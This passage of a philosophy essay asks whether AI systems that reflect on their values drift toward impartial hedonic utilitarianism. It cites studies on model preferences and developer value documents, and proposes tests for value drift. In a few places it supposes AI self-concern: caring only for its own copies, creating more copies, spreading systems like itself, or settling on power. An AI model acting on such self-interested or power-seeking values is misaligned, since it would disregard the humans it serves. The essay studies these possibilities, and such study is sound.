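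An AI that cared about all its copies could still give no weight to humans or to other kinds of AI. It could look impartial, because it would add up welfare across many separate minds and might create more copies to increase the total. But the utilitarian would have to explain why the AI should extend its concern to humans and other kinds of AI, which is the same difficulty Sidgwick had with the egoist.

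Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much they would help an AI spread systems like itself, and found that models' preferences were moderately aligned with these scores. When Stroganov told models to make themselves happier, 8 of the 18 final prompts didn't mention a user. Both results concern what models say, but they suggest that an AI could generalize its concern for itself without coming to care about everyone.

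If hedonism is true, an AI without feelings has no welfare of its own, so it has no self-interest to pursue. It wouldn't face Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and benevolence, but it might not care about anyone else either.

### The values developers ask for

Developers could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a theory in advance. Queloz notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell favors preference utilitarianism as the foundation for AI. An AI built this way would start out impartial and would only have to change its theory of welfare to become a hedonistic utilitarian.

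AI developers' published documents don't ask models to systematize their values. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks them to remain uncertain between moral views instead of adopting a fixed framework, and to be very cautious when their reasoning conflicts with values that most people share. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec consist largely of rules and defaults, and they set out whose instructions take priority in a conflict.

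An AI that followed Anthropic's document would start with several values and some credence in utilitarianism, so the argument from moral uncertainty could apply to it. But the document also strengthens conservatism, because the AI would have to treat a conclusion that it should secretly kill one patient to save five as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong. An AI that followed OpenAI's rules might systematize them into obedience, which could lead to any theory its users held.

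Training can also directly change the values a model starts with. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced its political bias, including in situations outside its training. If developers can change a model's values this easily, the values it settles on may depend more on the developers than on the arguments.

### What would count as evidence of drift?

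More utilitarian answers to trolley problems would be weak evidence, as they are in people. A better test would be to start several models with clearly different values, ask each to reflect for a long time, and see whether they all came to care only about pleasure and pain. Their answers would have to distinguish hedonism from its closest rivals, for example by rating Ana's life as no better for her than her twin's life in the experience machine is for the twin. They should also give equal value to lives in different countries, and twice as much value to saving 2,000 people as to saving 1,000.

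The result would be more convincing if it stayed the same across different wordings, languages and contexts, and if the models acted on their new values even when that meant sacrificing other goals. Researchers would also need to rule out imitation. They could train some models on text with little or no utilitarian philosophy and check whether those models reached the same view for reasons that weren't in their training text.

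The claim that systematic reflection leads an AI to impartial hedonic utilitarianism would be weaker if models became more consistent as they reflected but kept several basic values, or if they simplified their values into something else, such as obedience or power. It would also be weaker if models that started with different values each settled on a stable position and kept it after considering the best arguments for utilitarianism. To make the claim testable, a utilitarian would have to say in advance how much reflection is enough.
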